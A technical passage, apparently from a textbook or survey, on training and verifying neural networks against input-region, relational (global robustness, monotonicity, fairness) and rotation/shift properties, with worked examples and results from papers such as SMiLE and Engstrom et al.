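The drone example shows how badly an enclosing box can distort a property. The far-above rule requires an output of at least 0.187, and its mirror image below the line requires at most 0.187. The regions where the two rules apply don't overlap, but their enclosing boxes, taken from the ranges of the data, overlap on about 77% of all positions. Throughout that overlap, the network would have to output exactly 0.187.

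A program can search the enclosing box and discard any point outside the true region. This works for the triangle, which fills half of its square. With six inputs between 0 and 1 whose sum is at most 1, the region fills only 1/720 of the box, so nearly every random starting point would be outside it.

Splitting a region into boxes is exact for φ6, which consists of two boxes, but can only approximate a sloped boundary. Ten vertical strips covering the triangle have 10% more area than it does, and doubling the number of strips halves the excess. The drone's slope involves only two of the six inputs, so a few dozen strips would be enough. A slope that involves all six could need a fine grid in nearly every direction. Training also has to search every piece, since any of them may contain a violation. Verifiers split regions too, but to tighten their bounds.

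### Penalties for leaving the region

A search can also treat the region's limits as part of the loss. For the triangle, it would maximise

C(θ, x) − μ · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

where C is the loss from the postcondition and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The search needs no projection onto the sloping edge, and the method also accepts non-convex constraints.

Choosing μ is difficult. Suppose C rises by 3 for each unit that x₁ + x₂ increases. With μ = 1, the total still rises by 2 per unit outside the triangle, so the search keeps moving away from it. With μ = 5, the total falls by 2 per unit outside, and the search crosses back and forth over the edge. Its last point may lie on either side, so a program should keep the worst point it has found that satisfies the precondition, not the last one.

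*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) describes an attack on networks that take tabular data, where one column often depends on others. In a loan record, for example, the monthly payment depends on the amount, the interest rate and the term. The attack subtracts a penalty for each violated constraint from the classification loss and takes a gradient step. It then projects the result onto an ε-ball around the original record and repairs some of the remaining violations. In the printed formula, every penalty has a weight of one, so the search can leave the region of valid records when doing so raises the loss by more than the penalties.

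*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) explains that the repair step rounds whole-number features and recomputes any feature that a constraint sets equal to a formula. The step does not repair other relations between features, because correcting one could break another. Since repair comes after the projection, it can also move a record back outside the ε-ball. The approach is still used despite these weaknesses. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies a version with an adaptive step size to large pretrained models for tables.

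### Frank–Wolfe steps

The Frank–Wolfe method, published in 1956, never leaves the region, so it needs no projection. If g is the gradient at the current point x, each step finds the allowed point v that maximises g · v, and then moves part of the way towards it:

x ← (1 − γ)x + γv, with γ between 0 and 1.

In a polytope, some corner always maximises g · v. At (0.2, 0.2) in the triangle, with gradient (2, 1), the values of g · v at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 0, 2 and 1. The search therefore moves towards (1, 0), and γ = 0.5 takes it halfway there, to (0.6, 0.1). The new point lies on the segment between two allowed points, so it is also allowed if the region is convex. This reasoning fails in a region with gaps, since the point halfway between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5, which the two-interval rule excludes.

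Minimizing a linear function over a general polytope takes a linear program, while projecting onto the polytope takes a quadratic program. *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets* (Combettes, 2021) compared the two tasks on several common sets, because the claim that linear minimization is easier had rested largely on intuition. *High-precision linear minimization is no slower than projection* (Woodstock, 2025) proved that, for any closed, bounded convex set, projecting a single point far away in the right direction gives an almost exact solution to the linear problem. Linear minimization is therefore never harder than projection in order of magnitude, though it may not be easier.

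*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compares the Frank-Wolfe method with PGD on ℓ1 balls, which are polytopes. In two dimensions an ℓ1 ball is a diamond, and moving from its center to a corner changes only one input. The table gives the results for a CIFAR-10 network that was 94.37% accurate before the attack. The ℓ1 ball had a radius of 64/255, and FGSM, included for reference, used an ℓ∞ ball.

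| Attack | Steps | Accuracy after the attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 20.9% | 0.154 |
| PGD | 1 | 94.26% | 0.162 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 1 | 92.88% | 0.001 |
| PGD | 10 | 94.19% | 1.305 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 10 | 92.08% | 0.013 |

Korotkova and Katrutsa conclude that Frank–Wolfe attacks are stronger and faster. But projection probably explains little of the difference in speed. FGSM needs no ℓ1 projection, yet it took almost as long as one step of PGD. On a vision transformer, a much larger network, five steps took 1.94 seconds with Frank–Wolfe and 2.09 seconds with PGD.

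The PGD attack was also suspiciously weak, since ten steps fooled the network on fewer than 0.2% of images. It changed about 2,957 of the 3,072 values in an average image, while Frank–Wolfe changed about three. Sign steps would produce this pattern, because they change every value equally and the projection then shrinks all the changes by the same amount. PGD with the full gradient might do much better.

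Frank–Wolfe also works inside a training loop. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) replaced PGD with it and obtained similar robustness. That work concerned norm balls, so it doesn't show how well the method trains networks over a polytope specified by an engineer.

The standard step size can reduce the variety of random starts during training. Korotkova and Katrutsa give it as γ = 2/(k + 2) at step k, counting from zero. The first step therefore has γ = 1 and goes straight to a corner, and starts that reach the same corner follow the same path from there. A smaller initial γ avoids this.

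### Changing the variables

Sometimes a formula can turn a box into the required region. PGD then searches the box by clipping, and the chain rule carries the gradient back through the formula. To apply this to the drone's far-above rule, let u be a number between 0 and 1 and compute the height as

y = (2 − x) + u(2.20 + x).

With u = 0, the drone is 2 metres above the line, and with u = 1, its height is 4.20 metres, the greatest in the data. At x = 10 and u = 0.5, its height is −1.9 metres, which is 8.1 metres above the line. Every pair of x and u within constant bounds satisfies the rule, and every allowed position corresponds to such a pair. The formula can be added as a layer in front of the network, so software that stores only constant bounds could train on the exact rule. Kessler and colleagues used extra layers for a similar purpose, to rescale inputs for a tool that could not rescale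 them itself.

The repair step for tables computes a dependent feature from the others, so it resembles a partial change of variables. But the attack computes its gradient as if that feature were independent, and overwrites the value afterwards. A true change of variables would include this dependence in the gradient. Searches over image rotations do this by using the angle as the variable.

One drawback is that equal steps in the box become unequal steps in the region. In the drone data, u covers 2.68 metres of height at the smallest horizontal position and 43.91 metres at the largest. Uniform random starts are therefore about 16 times as dense at the smallest position as at the largest.

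The formula can also make a search get stuck at the wrong corner. The triangle is the image of the unit square under x₁ = u₁ and x₂ = u₂(1 − u₁). Suppose the loss is x₁ + 2x₂, which is highest at the corner (0, 1). PGD in the triangle always reaches that corner if it uses the full gradient. In the new variables, a search from u = (0.9, 0.1) with a step size of 0.2 moves to (1, 0.14) after clipping. There x₂ is zero for every u₂, so the gradient for u₂ is zero, while the gradient for u₁ still points out of the square. The search therefore stays at the triangle's corner (1, 0), where the loss is half as high. Swapping the roles of the two inputs fixes this, but the search can then get stuck at (0, 1) when the loss is highest at (1, 0).

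## Properties that compare two inputs

An engineer can check a rule such as φ2 one input at a time, because each input in the region either breaks the rule or doesn't. Other requirements concern how the output changes between inputs, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs. Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, call these relational properties. For two inputs, they have the form

for every x and x′, if P(x, x′) then Q(f(x), f(x′)).

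Both inputs range over the whole input space, which is usually a box. Three such properties are common for a network with one output:

- Global robustness: if no coordinate of x and x′ differs by more than ε, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.
- Monotonicity: if x′ is at least as high as x in one chosen input and equal to it in all the others, then f(x′) ≥ f(x). For example, an estimate of a machine's wear should never fall as its hours of use rise.
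- Individual fairness: if x and x′ differ only in a protected attribute, such as race, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

### What a search from data points misses

PGD training keeps x at a data point and searches only for x′, as with the drone's smoothness rule. If each input has n coordinates, the search therefore varies only n of the pair's 2n coordinates.

Suppose a network with one input should be monotone, and the data points are 0.2 and 0.8. The output is 0.2 at x = 0.2, rises to 0.6 at x = 0.4, falls to 0.4 at x = 0.6, and rises again to 0.8 at x = 0.8. A search upwards from 0.2 finds no output below 0.2, and a search downwards from 0.8 finds no output above 0.8. Together, these searches cover every input from 0.2 to 0.8, but they miss the counterexample (0.4, 0.6), which a search can find only if it can move both inputs.

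Training for robustness around data points also constrains pairs of inputs within the same ball, but with a looser tolerance. If the output stays within δ of f(x₀) throughout the ball around x₀, then any two inputs in that ball have outputs within 2δ of each other.

Verifiers handle the local and global versions in almost the same way. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) reduces local standard robustness to an ordinary verification problem by placing two copies of the network side by side. One copy's input is fixed at the data point, and the other's must lie in the ball around it. Letting the first input vary too turns this into global robustness, with twice as many free inputs.

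### Searching for both inputs

PGD can search for a pair by gradient ascent on f(x′) − f(x) in both inputs at once. For global robustness, the constraint linking the inputs is easy to handle. In each coordinate, the two values form a point in a square, and the limits xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ ε and x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ ε cut off two corners. The resulting region is a box with two parallel sloping limits, like the drone's on-course rule, so the same projection works one coordinate at a time. With ε = 0.1, the values 0.30 and 0.50 move to 0.35 and 0.45.

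A change of variables makes even this projection unnecessary. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use one in a verifier. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, they write

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

with a, b and c between −1 and 1. The shared variable a sets the rough position of the pair, and b and c move each input by up to 0.05. These formulas give every allowed pair and no others. PGD could therefore search over a, b and c by clipping alone, with three variables per coordinate instead of two.

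Fairness is easier to handle when the protected attribute has only two values, because x then determines x′, and a search over the other inputs covers the whole property without doubling the number of variables. Monotonicity can also be stated in terms of x alone in principle, since it holds exactly when the derivative with respect to the chosen input is never negative. But PGD can't use this test on networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The derivative of such a network is constant on each linear piece, so the gradient PGD would need to follow is zero.

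A pair also has no label to use as a target for its outputs. Suppose a search finds a pair with outputs of 0.2 and 0.6 where the tolerance is 0.1. The update moves the outputs closer together, but 0.2 and 0.3 satisfy the property as well as 0.9 and 1.0 do. A network with a constant output satisfies all three properties, and only the ordinary loss on the data keeps training from producing one.

### Why a classifier cannot always keep its label

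For classifiers, the natural version of global robustness requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label. No classifier that uses more than one label on a connected region can satisfy this. If inputs a and b in the region have different labels, we can go from a to b through other inputs in the region in steps no longer than ε. The label must change on at least one step, and the two ends of that step violate the property. For example, if a straight line of length 1 joins a and b within the region and ε is 0.1, at least one of ten equal steps along it gives a counterexample.

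Training for this property can therefore succeed only if the network ends up giving every input the same label. Otherwise, updates just move the boundary between labels, and a thorough search finds a new counterexample at the new boundary. Local robustness avoids this problem because the data points can all lie more than ε from the boundary.

The argument doesn't apply to numerical outputs, which can change gradually. For example, the function f(x) = 2x satisfies global robustness with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. The argument also doesn't apply if the input space consists of separate parts more than ε apart and each part has only one label.

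*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) avoids the contradiction by letting the classifier abstain. Under its definition, two inputs within ε of each other must never get different labels, but either may get the output ⊥, meaning "no answer". The walk from a to b then crosses a strip at least ε wide where the network abstains.

Their network decides when to abstain from a bound on how fast its scores can change. Let Kᵢ be an upper bound on the change in score yᵢ per unit of distance, valid over the whole input space. If class j has the highest score, the score for abstaining is

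y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [ yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε ].

The network answers j only if yⱼ is higher than y⊥. Suppose two classes have scores of 3 and 1, and both bounds are 2. With ε = 0.4, the score for abstaining is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, so the network answers. With ε = 0.6, that score is 3.4, so the network abstains.

If the network answers at an input, the original classifier gives the same label everywhere within ε of that input. Running this test with ε/2 is enough for global robustness at distance ε. Two inputs within ε of each other have a midpoint within ε/2 of both. If the network answers at both inputs, the classifier's label at the midpoint must match both answers, so the answers agree.

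Training needs no search for counterexamples. Leino and colleagues treat ⊥ as an extra class that is never correct and use an ordinary classification loss. They compute the bounds by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference between inputs. Because these bounds hold for all inputs, the loss at the data points also discourages steep changes where there are no data.

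On MNIST, their network was both correct and certified on 63% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, several percentage points better than earlier methods. The property does not ensure that a network is useful, since a network that always abstains satisfies it.

The certificate is valid only if the bounds are true upper bounds. Leino and colleagues compute the stretch factors by an iterative method that approaches each factor from below, so stopping early can give a bound that is slightly too low. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) instead computes sound bounds after training with a program written in Dafny, a language that supports machine-checked proofs of correctness.

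### Using confidence to decide which pairs count

Another way to exclude the boundary is to ignore inputs on which the classifier has low confidence. Athavale and colleagues compare two versions. An earlier, asymmetric version requires equal labels if the confidence at one of the two inputs exceeds a threshold. Their new, symmetric version requires this only if the confidence exceeds the threshold at both.

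For example, let a classifier label inputs A when x ≥ 0 and B when x < 0, with confidence 1/(1 + e^(−|x|)). The confidence exceeds 75% when |x| is above about 1.099, so confident A inputs and confident B inputs are at least 2.197 apart. With ε = 1.5, the symmetric property holds, but the asymmetric one fails because the inputs 1.1 and −0.4 are 1.5 apart and have different labels, and the classifier is confident at 1.1.

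If a system rejects every answer below the threshold, the symmetric version is the same as Leino and colleagues' definition, with rejection as the abstain output. The asymmetric version suits a system that acts on every answer, but far fewer networks satisfy it.

Both versions hold trivially if the confidence never exceeds the threshold in the region, because there are then no pairs to compare. A proof is therefore more informative when it comes with an input from the region whose confidence exceeds the threshold.

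### SMiLE: training until a solver finds no pair

SMiLE, published in November 2025, combines training with an exact search for pairs, and changes the network's structure to make that search manageable. It was tested on all three properties from the start of this section.

The main part of the network, called the backbone, turns the input into a vector of eight numbers. Two much simpler auxiliary networks compute a lower and an upper limit for each number. The network clips the vector to these limits, and a linear layer turns the result into the output. The output therefore comes from some vector within the limits, whatever the backbone does. If the property holds for every such vector, it holds for the network, so the solver can ignore the backbone. The disadvantage is that training may remove pairs of vectors that the backbone would never produce.

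Training has three phases:

1. Pretraining fits the backbone and both auxiliary networks to the data. It also penalises lower limits that exceed upper limits, because clipping would then block most of the gradient.
2. In the main phase, a mixed-integer solver looks for two inputs, and a vector within the limits for each, that violate the property. Training reduces the ordinary loss plus a weighted penalty for this violation, and the weight grows until the violation disappears. The solver then looks for another pair.
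3. Posttraining no longer uses the data. It alternates between finding a violating pair and changing the weights slightly to remove it, until the solver proves that no such pair exists. If it runs out of steps, the solver still gives an upper bound on the remaining violation.

An earlier version of SMiLE, for properties of single inputs, corrected violations by changing only the final linear layer. This fails for pairs because the limits tend to stay wide so that the backbone can fit the data, and the solver then picks vectors at opposite extremes for the two inputs. The final layer can map such distant vectors to similar outputs only by becoming almost constant. The new version therefore also changes the auxiliary networks, which can narrow the limits.

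Francobaldi and colleagues trained 39 networks, and the solver proved the property for every one of them.

The monotonicity experiment with SMiLE used nine functions of the form y = x + α sin(ωx), with α from 2 to 4 and ω from 0.4 to 0.8. The slope is 1 + αω cos(ωx), so when αω is greater than 1, as it is for eight of the nine, the function decreases somewhere over a wide enough range. For those eight, SMiLE had to depart from the data to stay monotone, and its fit worsened as the functions became less monotone.

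For global robustness, the task was to decide whether an MNIST digit is a zero. The backbone had six convolutional layers, and the auxiliary networks were linear. The baseline was CROWN-IBP, a form of certified training applied to the region around each data point. The percentages are for 1,000 test images.

| ε | Training | Correct | Correct under PGD attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
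| 0.01 | Data only | 99.6% | 99.5% | 0% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| | SMiLE | 98.8% | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| 0.1 | Data only | 99.6% | 66.8% | 0% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| | SMiLE | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.6% |

The result at ε = 0.1 is less impressive than it looks. About one MNIST digit in ten is a zero, so a network that always answers "not zero" would be correct and certified on about 90% of images. CROWN-IBP does much better, although it proves robustness only around individual images.

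SMiLE's advantage is its speed after training. Its proof covers every pair of possible images, so certifying an answer only requires checking that the output is further from zero than the tolerance. Predicting and certifying all 1,000 images took 0.03 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for CROWN-IBP.

In the individual fairness experiments, the networks predicted reoffending, law school admission and local crime rates, with race as the protected attribute. SMiLE's networks were more accurate than those of CertiFair, an earlier method that gives no guarantee for individual inputs. Changing a person's race in the test data also changed the output of SMiLE's networks far less than that of ordinary networks.

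The guarantee weakens as the tolerance grows. For law school admission, the tolerances ranged from 1 to 5, measured on the network's output before its conversion to a probability. A tolerance of 5 allows two people who differ only in race to receive probabilities of 8% and 92%, and a tolerance of 1 allows 38% and 62%. The property also permits discrimination through other inputs that correlate with race.

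### Which networks can be checked

Proving a relational property for an ordinary network is much harder, because the verifier has to analyse every layer for two inputs at once. The usual approach computes a range for each unit in both copies of the network, but subtracting these ranges can overestimate how much the copies differ. In a small example from Athavale and colleagues, both copies receive the same input, yet the subtraction allows a difference anywhere from −1 to 1. Newer tools also track the difference between the copies from layer to layer, which gives exactly zero in this example.

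If a verifier splits the input region in half and checks only pairs within each half, it misses pairs with one input in each half. A training program that searches each piece of a region separately can miss such pairs too.

Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, proved confidence-based robustness for networks with up to 500 ReLU units, whereas the earlier method had reached 15. The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe succeeded within two hours. No threshold below 60% was tried.

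| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam prediction | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 60% | 60% |
| Particle classification at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 80% | 90% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 60% | 70% |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60% | 60% |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 90% | 99% |

For activity recognition, the proofs cover the entire input space, and ε = 0.01 is 1/200 of each sensor's range. The ACAS Xu result covers a much smaller region, with the same limits as the box for φ2. A quick check found no input in that region with confidence above the threshold, so the guarantee may not apply to any input.

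*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger networks, with up to 9,518 units, on the numerical form of global robustness. Its tool, SABRE, first tries an existing verifier called RaVeN. If that fails, SABRE picks a unit and splits the problem into two cases, according to which copy of the network gives that unit the higher value. RaVeN alone settled 115 of 817 problems, and splitting settled another 204, leaving about 61% unsolved.

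The tests on image networks were "global" in a restricted sense, because Fukuda and colleagues considered only pairs of images inside a small ball around a chosen image. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ball's radius was at most 12/256 of the brightness range, and the two images in a pair could differ by at most 3/256 in any pixel.

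## Rotations, weather and other meaningful changes to an input

A photograph of a traffic sign and the same photograph tilted by ten degrees form a pair that should get the same label. In pixel space the two can be far apart, so a limit on ‖x − x′‖ is a poor description of such pairs, but a limit on the angle describes them well. Let T(x, a) be the image that results from applying a change a to the image x, where a is a short list of numbers such as an angle and a shift. If A is the set of allowed changes and y is the label of x, the property is

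for every a in A, f(T(x, a)) gives class y the highest score.

Training for it uses the familiar min-max objective, with a search over a instead of over pixels:

minimise over θ: E₍x,y₎∼D [ max over a ∈ A of L(θ, T(x, a), y) ].

The method still starts from a data point and gives its changed versions the same label. It drops only the assumption that pixel distance measures how much an image has changed.

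### The search space is a box, but the images form a curve

Each parameter usually has its own constant limits, so A is a box and PGD can project onto it by clipping. The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the angle by multiplying the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel by the derivative of that pixel with respect to the angle, then adding up the products. This requires T to be differentiable. A rotated pixel rarely lands exactly on another pixel's position, so programs compute the new image by bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels and is differentiable almost everywhere.

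In pixel space, the same set of images is not convex. Take an image with a single row of three pixels, (1, 0, 0), and let a be the distance it is shifted to the right, up to 2 pixels. A shift of 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), a shift of 1 gives (0, 1, 0), and a shift of 2 gives (0, 0, 1). The midpoint between the original image and the one shifted by 2 is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which has two faint dots instead of one bright dot, and no shift produces it. Projecting an arbitrary image onto the set would require searching for the shift that best reproduces it, whereas clipping a to the range from 0 to 2 requires no search.

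### Ten random tries beat two hundred gradient steps

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) found that PGD works badly here, even though it has only three parameters to search and the projection is easy. The attacker could rotate each image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to roughly 10% of its size in each direction. The shift limit was 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for 299-by-299 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Black pixels filled the corners that a rotation left empty.

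They compared four attacks on ordinarily trained networks. The weakest applied one random transformation. The gradient attack took 200 PGD steps in the three parameters, with each step 0.01 times the parameter's range. "Worst-of-10" drew ten random transformations and kept the one on which the network did worst. A grid search tried every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 in all. The table gives the networks' accuracy under attack.

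| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy slightly less than a single random transformation did, even though the steps were long enough to cover twice the range of each parameter in total. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the test with CIFAR-10 images on a larger black canvas, so that rotation cut off none of the picture, and the grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6%.

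Many images fooled the network only when they were both rotated and shifted. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 66.2% under a grid of shifts alone, 24.7% under a grid of rotations alone, and 2.8% under both together.

### Why three parameters are harder than three thousand

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift for a few images and found many local maxima, most of them low. The angles that fooled an ImageNet network were often scattered among angles it classified correctly. In a small pixel ball, by contrast, the many local maxima have similar heights, so any of them is good enough.

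The number of dimensions probably explains part of the difference. A search over the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image stops only where no small change to any of its 3,072 values raises the loss, while a search over one angle and two shifts has only three values to change. Interpolation may also add some low peaks. A half-pixel shift blurs a sharp line and the next half-pixel makes it sharp again, so the loss may rise and fall with every pixel of movement.

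Flat areas caused trouble on MNIST, where the plots had fewer peaks. The three-pixel image shows how a flat area arises. Suppose the loss grows with the brightness of the third pixel, which is max(0, a − 1) after a shift of a. For any shift below 1, the bright dot hasn't reached the third pixel, so the gradient is zero and a gradient search that starts at 0.5 never moves. If its starting point is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, the search gets stuck half the time, while the chance that ten random shifts from the same range all fall below 1 is 1 in 1,024.

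Random sampling has its own weakness. If a share p of the allowed transformations fools the network, k random draws include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Ten draws have an 89% chance of including a harmful transformation when p is 20%, but less than a 10% chance when p is 1%. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a few harmful transformations, but that the network misclassified about one in ten of the MNIST digits it normally got right on at least a fifth of the grid. This explains why worst-of-10 was much stronger than the gradient attack but still far weaker than the grid.

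### Training on the worst of ten

A grid search in every training step would multiply the training time by hundreds, so Engstrom and colleagues used a method called worst-of-10. For each example, they drew ten transformations, ran the network on all of them, and updated the weights on the one with the highest loss. This takes ten forward passes and one backward pass, compared with one of each in ordinary training, and it made training about six times as long. The method doesn't need the gradient of T, so it would work even if T were rendering software that doesn't provide gradients.

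The next table compares worst-of-10 with ordinary data augmentation, which trains on one random transformation of each example. All transformations stay within the attacker's limits.

| Training | MNIST, grid | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0% | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| PGD on an ℓ∞ ball | 1.2% | 80.2% | 6.0% | – | – |
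| One random transformation | 95.8% | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 | 97.3% | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |

On MNIST, training on random transformations was nearly enough. On CIFAR-10, training on the worst of ten random transformations added another ten percentage points. The gap on ImageNet is larger but less convincing, because augmentation also lowered that network's accuracy on unaltered images by ten points, while the supposedly harder worst-of-10 training didn't lower it at all. Something else may have gone wrong in the augmentation run.

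PGD training on a pixel ball gave almost no protection against rotations, and on MNIST it made the network much more vulnerable to them. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel noise with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy were roughly additive, so a developer who cares about both kinds of change has to train for both.

They also tried a defence that doesn't change the network's weights. The system classifies several copies of the image, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and outputs the most common answer. Combined with worst-of-10 training on a slightly wider range of transformations, this voting raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the grid attack from 71.2% to 81.5%. Without that training, voting could reduce accuracy. An ordinary MNIST network's accuracy under attack fell from 26.0% to 18.8%, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered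 images fell by 12 percentage points.

### A weak attack that is useful in training

Gradient search looks better as a source of training examples. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, used the same limits on rotations and shifts but only five gradient steps, which made the search even less informative as an attack than the 200 steps. A CIFAR-10 network trained with it classified 91.8% of unaltered images correctly, 89.9% under the gradient attack, and 69.7% under the grid search. Testing the network with the search used to train it would have overestimated its accuracy by 20 points.

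Yet 69.7% under the grid is a large improvement on their ordinary network's 9.5%. One likely reason is that an attack searches only once for each image, while training searches again on every pass through the data. With their settings, training used each CIFAR-10 image about 100 times, starting the search from a different random point each time. Even if most of the searches hardly moved, the network would still train on about 100 versions of the image.

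Yang and colleagues obtained better results by changing the loss. They added a penalty

λ ‖f(x) − f(T(x, a))‖²,

which compares the network's scores for the original and the transformed image, and where λ sets the penalty's weight. This is close to the postcondition of standard robustness. The table gives accuracy under the grid attack for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street.

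| Transformation used in training | SVHN, no penalty | SVHN, penalty | CIFAR-10, no penalty | CIFAR-10, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random | 82.6% | 90.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Worst-of-10 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 71.2% | 75.9% |
| Five gradient steps | 87.3% | 92.3% | 69.7% | 77.8% |

With the penalty, a single random transformation did as well as worst-of-10 without it and took much less computation, so the loss mattered at least as much as the search. Gradient steps also overtook worst-of-10 once the penalty was added, although on SVHN the difference is within the variation between training runs. The penalty may help because cross-entropy has almost no gradient at a transformed image that the network already classifies confidently, which is where a weak search often ends. The penalty still has a gradient there if the transformation has changed the scores.

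The comparison slightly favours the penalty, because Yang and colleagues chose λ by its results on the test images. But a wide range of values of λ beat training without a penalty, so this choice is unlikely to account for gaps of five or ten points. Raising the number of random draws in the search from 10 to 20 added less than one point on CIFAR-10 and took about three times as long.

The grid can also overestimate accuracy. Testing some of the networks on a grid of 7,500 transformations instead of 775 lowered their accuracy on CIFAR-10 by another one to two and a half percentage points.

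Another option is to build the symmetry into the network's structure. One such network, designed to treat an image the same way after a shift, reflection or quarter turn, scored 16.9% under the grid attack on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 71.6% after training with random rotations. It scored higher than an ordinary network trained the same way, but lower than ordinary networks trained with a search and a penalty. Quarter turns are a different requirement from tilts of up to 30 degrees, so this result is weak evidence about symmetry in general.

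### When robustness need not cost accuracy

Training on pixel balls usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Yang and colleagues prove that robustness to transformations need not lower accuracy. Suppose every image belongs to exactly one family, such as all the slightly tilted versions of one photograph, and the tilt carries no information about the label. A network that gives the same output for every image in a family then loses no accuracy, because it ignores only irrelevant information. Pixel balls don't sort images into separate families, since one image can lie in the balls around many others.

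The proof assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent every such function. In the experiments, accuracy on unaltered SVHN images rose from 95.5% to as much as 96.5%, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by one or two points in most cases. Learning to ignore the angle helps on ordinary SVHN test images because house numbers already appear at many angles in the data, whereas most CIFAR-10 objects are upright.

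The search can't follow the families exactly, because nobody knows how far a given photograph is already tilted. If a family runs from −15 to 15 degrees, a photograph at one end has to rotate 30 degrees to reach the other. The search therefore has to allow 30 degrees in both directions for every image, so a photograph already at 15 degrees can end up at 45. The label has to stay correct over this wider range, which it wouldn't for a handwritten 6 if the range included 180 degrees, where the 6 becomes a 9.

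### More parameters, and proofs between the grid points

Adding parameters quickly makes a grid impractical. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) allows six parameters: two shifts, a rotation of up to 30 degrees, a slant of up to 20 degrees, and separate stretching of width and height by factors from 0.6 to 1.4. Testing five values for each of the three new parameters would increase the number of transformations from 775 to 96,875.

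Barbany Mayor replaces both the grid and the gradient with an evolution strategy. For each training image, the program stores the worst transformation found so far and tries a random one nearby. If the new one is at least as bad for the network, the program keeps it and lengthens the next random step by 50%. Otherwise it shortens the next step by about 10%. Each pass through the data starts from the transformations stored in the previous pass, on the assumption that the worst transformation changes little between passes. The search can get stuck at a local maximum, so the program restores the original step size when the steps become too short. The method needs only a test of whether a transformation is allowed, so the allowed set doesn't have to be a box.

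None of these searches can prove that a rotation property holds. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) points out that even testing a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees leaves gaps. Testing every case is possible only for changes that come in discrete steps, such as shifting an image by up to 3 whole pixels in each direction, which gives 49 images.

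Their solution is to write T as extra layers in front of the network. The input of the enlarged network is a, and an ordinary verifier for norm balls can then check a ball of parameters. Some changes fit exactly into the layers that networks already use. If b changes the brightness of a pixel x and c changes the contrast, the new value is (1 + c)x + b, cut off at 0 and 1. With z for the value before the cut, two ReLU units compute it:

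ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

For z = 1.3, this gives 1.3 − 0.3 = 1, as it should. Mohapatra and colleagues also write changes in hue, saturation and lightness as such layers.

Enclosing all the changed images in a pixel ball makes the set to verify far too large. Brightening or darkening a digit by up to 0.1 changes every pixel by the same amount, so the possible images form a line segment. The smallest ℓ∞ ball around them also contains every image in which some pixels get brighter and others get darker by up to 0.1. By requiring the pixels to change together, Mohapatra and colleagues proved robustness to changes 100 to 1,000 times as large as the same verifiers could handle with pixel balls. Splitting the parameter range into pieces enlarged the proved range by another 100% to 300%.

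Certified training can use such sets too. Ayers, Eiras and colleagues (2020), in *PaRoT*, describe software that encloses the set of changed inputs in a simple shape, passes the shape through the network, and trains on the worst output the resulting bounds allow. One of its shapes is a hybrid zonotope, a set of the form

{c + Ev + b∘w : every |vᵢ| ≤ 1 and every |wⱼ| ≤ 1},

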